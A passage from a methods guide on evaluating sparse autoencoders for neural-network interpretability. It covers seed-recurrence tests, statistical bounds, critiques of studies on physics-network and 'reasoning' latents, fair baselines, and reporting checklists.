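Li also checked the matching procedure by testing a copy of each SAE with its latents reordered and rescaled in ways that cancelled out. Every latent in this copy should have matched its counterpart, whereas the copy with shuffled encoder vectors described earlier should fail. A bug in the matching code would probably show up here before it could affect a result.

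A feature can be real even if an SAE with a different dictionary size has no single matching latent, because the larger SAE may have split it. Li therefore also tried to reproduce a latent's contribution with up to eight latents from the other SAE, adding the most helpful one at each step. If a group of latents succeeds where a single one fails, the second SAE has the information but divides it differently. If no group succeeds, a probe trained on the raw activations can still test whether the model represents the concept.

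### How many seeds are enough?

Suppose the apology latent has a counterpart in 4 out of 4 new SAEs. Let p be its reappearance probability. If the seeds are independent, the chance of four matches in four runs is p⁴. The lowest value of p that this result doesn't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, satisfies

p⁴ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

A latent that is missing from more than half of all runs could therefore pass this test about one time in twenty. The table gives the corresponding lower bound for other numbers of seeds.

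| New SAEs, all with a counterpart | Lower bound on p |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 0.72 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

A single miss costs a lot. Ten matches out of ten give a lower bound of 0.74, and nine out of ten give 0.61.

Four seeds are enough to rule out a one-off. A latent with a reappearance probability of 0.05 would match in all four runs only about six times in a million. On GPT-2, many latents recur in nearly every run and few have intermediate probabilities, so a latent that matches in all four runs probably has a reappearance probability well above the lower bound of 0.47. Applying this higher estimate to a new SAE assumes that it behaves like the GPT-2 ones, which the bound doesn't require.

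The bound assumes that the team chose the latent before looking at the new SAEs. If the team tests 100 latents that each have a p of 0.47, about five will match in all four runs. The runs also test only the effect of what the seeds changed. If every run used the same text in the same order, they don't show how the latent depends on the text.

### When the conclusion holds but the latents change

Some conclusions can hold even if no particular latent recurs across SAEs. *PhysSAE*, from September 2026, claims to have found such a conclusion in physics-informed neural networks. These networks predict a physical quantity at a given position and time, and are trained with a penalty for violating a known equation. The study trained three networks for each of six equations, and three SAEs for each network. Only 1.5% of latents had a similarity above 0.7 to their match in another SAE trained on the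 same network.

For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of the solution, the researchers found the latent that tracked it best, removed it, and measured where the network's output changed. On average, 80% of the change fell within 32% of the grid of positions and times. When they instead removed principal components (directions from PCA, a standard statistical method), 80% of the change covered 59% of the grid. They conclude that this localisation is stable even though the latents are not.

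The paper's evidence for stability is weaker than its claim. It reports that results varied by less than 0.05 across networks for four of the six equations, but its main table lists spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, which may also include differences between physical quantities. The removal tests used only the first SAE for each network, so they did not compare SAE seeds.

There is also a simpler reason to expect localised effects from any seed. The SAEs read the last hidden layer, and the network's output is a weighted sum of that layer's entries. Removing latent k therefore changes the output at position x and time t by

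z_k(x, t) × (w · d_k)

where z_k is the latent's activation, d_k is its decoder vector and w holds the output weights. The second factor is the same everywhere, so the change has exactly the same shape as the latent's activations. Any latent that fires in few places will have a localised effect, whatever direction it writes. The stable result may therefore come from the sparsity that all the SAEs share, and tell us little about the physics. In line with this, the latents chosen for their physical meaning had less concentrated effects than matched random latents on four of the six equations, going by the paper's own definition. Its discussion treats the same figures as an advantage.

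The correlations are a better example of a conclusion that survives. One equation describes a wave moving at speed 30, and the quantity x − 30t identifies each point on the moving wave. Across the three networks trained on this equation, the best latent's correlation with that quantity averaged 0.943, with a spread of 0.008. The claim is that some latent tracks the quantity, so it doesn't matter which latent does so in each network.

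A researcher can test a finding by repeating the whole analysis on each new SAE and comparing the conclusions. The dictionary size should stay fixed, because a larger dictionary offers more latents to choose from. On one equation, the average correlation of the best latents rose from 0.855 with 128 latents to 0.964 with 512.

### A second look at "reasoning features"

A latent can recur in every run and still have the wrong label. Several studies have looked for "reasoning features" by picking latents that fire much more on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. But these solutions also contain stock phrases such as "Wait" and "Let's break down", so a latent could be picked just because it detects those phrases.

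Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, they took the 100 latents that best separated the two kinds of text. For each latent, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most strongly and inserted a few into ordinary web text.

Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the latents fired more after the insertion, by at least 0.2 standard deviations. Many of the increases were much larger. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with maths problems as the reasoning text, 63 of the 100 latents rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations and only 10 showed a negligible change.

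They gave a sample of the remaining latents, up to 20 per combination, to another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. It guessed what each latent detected, then tried to break the label in two ways:

- It wrote text that contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning. This counted against the label if the latent reached more than half of its highest activation on the original reasoning passages.
- It reworded those passages without changing their meaning. This counted against the label if the latent stayed below 5% of that highest activation.

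None of the 248 latents tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or to academic phrasing such as "We are given". The latents still separate the two kinds of text, so the original measurements are still valid, but the re-test changes what the latents appear to represent.

The result applies to the selection method, not to any published list of latents, because Ma and colleagues chose their own candidates, even from the SAE that came from a 2025 study of reasoning features by Galichin and colleagues. Their standard is also strict, since a language model with up to ten rounds of attempts can probably find exceptions to many reasonable labels. Running the same search on latents for simple concepts, such as a particular language, would help show how much of the failure is specific to reasoning. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge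 that a model could represent reasoning across many latents, which their test would miss.

They attribute the result to a form of shrinkage. Suppose activations on reasoning text contain a fixed cue of strength 1, such as the word "wait", and variation of total length 1 spread evenly over 100 other directions, because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. Each of those directions then has a strength of about 0.1. With λ = 0.4, the L1 penalty lowers every activation by 0.2, so the cue keeps a strength of 0.8 while most of the others fall to zero. By their formula, at most about 5% of the squared length of the variation remains, compared with 64% for the cue.

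This calculation assumes that the dictionary contains all the right directions. The penalty would favour the cue in every run, so training with more seeds would not reveal the mistake. Testing a claim about a feature therefore involves checking its label as well as whether the feature recurs across runs.

### Testing whether one SAE is better

A team comparing two designs should match their L0, report how many latents are alive in each, and choose its main score in advance. With 34 scores and a 5% error rate, we would expect one or two to show a difference by chance.

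Suppose a new SAE gets 0.742 on the five-dataset version of one-latent probing, and the old one gets 0.722. The gain of 0.02 looks useful, but Chanin's audit found that differences below 0.035 could come from the scoring seed alone. Averaging over S scoring runs per SAE lowers this threshold to

t × s × √(2/S)

where s is the standard deviation between scoring runs, and t is 2.78 for one or three runs and 2.31 for five. The table applies the formula to the four published SAEs that Chanin scored repeatedly.

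| SAE | s | One run | Three runs | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 65,000 latents | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 latents | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Llama Scope, 32,000 latents | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

On the first SAE, a gain of 0.02 is too small to trust after one run, borderline after three and reliable after five, while on the second a single run would be enough.

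To claim that the new design is better, the team also has to train each design several times. Suppose three runs of the old design score 0.70, 0.72 and 0.75, and three runs of the new one score 0.73, 0.74 and 0.76. The averages again differ by 0.02, but the standard deviation between training runs is about 0.021, so the threshold is 2.78 × 0.021 × √(2/3), or about 0.047. The team would need about ten runs of each design for a difference of 0.02 to be reliable.

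A team can also check its scoring code with little effort by scoring a public SAE and comparing the results with published ones. Chanin's figures for one Gemma Scope SAE were within 0.012 of the published scores on eight of nine measures, and differed by 0.042 on the ninth, SCR with 500 latents switched off. Scoring a partly random SAE gives a baseline for how much of the score requires a trained dictionary.

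### Testing whether SAEs are useful for a task

Here the SAE competes with other methods, so the baseline needs as much care as the SAE. The rules given earlier for a fair steering test, choosing the concepts in advance and counting a missing latent as a failure, apply to other tasks as well. Four more rules make the comparison fair:

- Give every method the same tokens, layers and labelled examples.
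- Try about as many settings for the baseline as for the SAE, and choose between them on validation data.
- Test on data that differs from the training data, for instance in language or source.
- Repeat the comparison with an SAE trained from another seed.

The same rules apply to negative results, since a team can make SAEs look bad by searching fewer layers or latents for them than for the baseline.

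The choice of baselines also matters. The physics study removed directions in the same way for every method, so the comparison isolated how each method breaks up the activations. The SAEs' effects were between 1.2 and 4.2 times as concentrated as those of PCA. But the study also tested a simpler sparse dictionary, whose encoder has no ReLU. Its effects covered 34% of the grid on average, compared with 32% for the SAEs, and were more concentrated than the SAEs' on three of the six equations. With PCA as the only baseline, the SAEs' advantage would have looked much larger.

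### What a paper should report

Other researchers can only repeat these tests if they know which choices the team made.

| Choice | What to report |
|---|---|
| Activation scaling | One constant or one per token, how the team computed it, and which tokens it left out |
| Decoder norm | Unit norm or a penalty weighted by norm, and whether the released weights are rescaled |
| Sparsity | The rule, the value of λ or k, and the measured L0 |
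| Dictionary size | The total number of latents and the number alive |
| Dead latents | The definition, including the number of tokens, and any method for reviving latents |
| Training data | The number of distinct tokens, the number of training steps, and how the team sampled activations |
| Seeds | The number of runs, what each seed controls, and whether any SAEs share starting weights |
| Matching | The vectors compared, the threshold, and whether matching is one-to-one |
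| Scores | The version of each score, the number of scoring runs, and the spread between them |
| Baselines | The inputs, the number of settings tried, and the data used to choose between them |

Some of these entries look minor but can change the result. For example, Jedryszek and Crook's count of live latents is not comparable with counts based on firing.

How activations are sampled also affects the results. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to be as varied as possible. The varied samples gave higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons, while the random ones gave more faithful reconstructions. Two teams could therefore train on the same number of tokens and reach different conclusions about which SAE is better.

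### What the checks cost

Testing a label takes little compute because it doesn't require training a new SAE. For each combination, Ma and colleagues needed about one hour on a single GPU to select latents and insert tokens, and about two more to search for counterexamples. Repeating a score with new seeds adds only scoring time.

Recurrence tests take more compute, since each seed needs its own SAE. They are still practical on small networks. In the physics study, training all 18 networks and 54 SAEs and running the experiments took 1.2 hours on one consumer graphics card. On a large language model, four extra seeds mean repeating the original SAE training run four times.

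Training the extra SAEs on less data would save money, but results from Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this could make a stable latent look unstable.

### When only one released SAE is available

Researchers who rely on published SAEs and can't train their own can still test a latent's label with inserted phrases and paraphrases, remove the latent to see whether the model's output changes as expected, and compare the latent with a probe trained on the raw activations. The single-run predictor described earlier can also flag latents that are unlikely to recur, though it has only been tested on a few small models.

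Collections such as Gemma Scope include several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels for the same layer, so a researcher can check whether the latent appears in more than one dictionary. Because the whole collection used one seed, agreement within it is weaker evidence than a match between independent runs. The researcher should also describe the result as a property of the latent, such as "this latent fires on apologies", and not claim that the model has a single feature for apologies.

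Training just one more SAE with a new seed gives a good estimate of how many latents recur on average, because it tests thousands of them at once. It gives much weaker evidence about any particular latent. By the earlier formula, one match in one run gives a lower bound of only 0.05 on the probability that the latent reappears.
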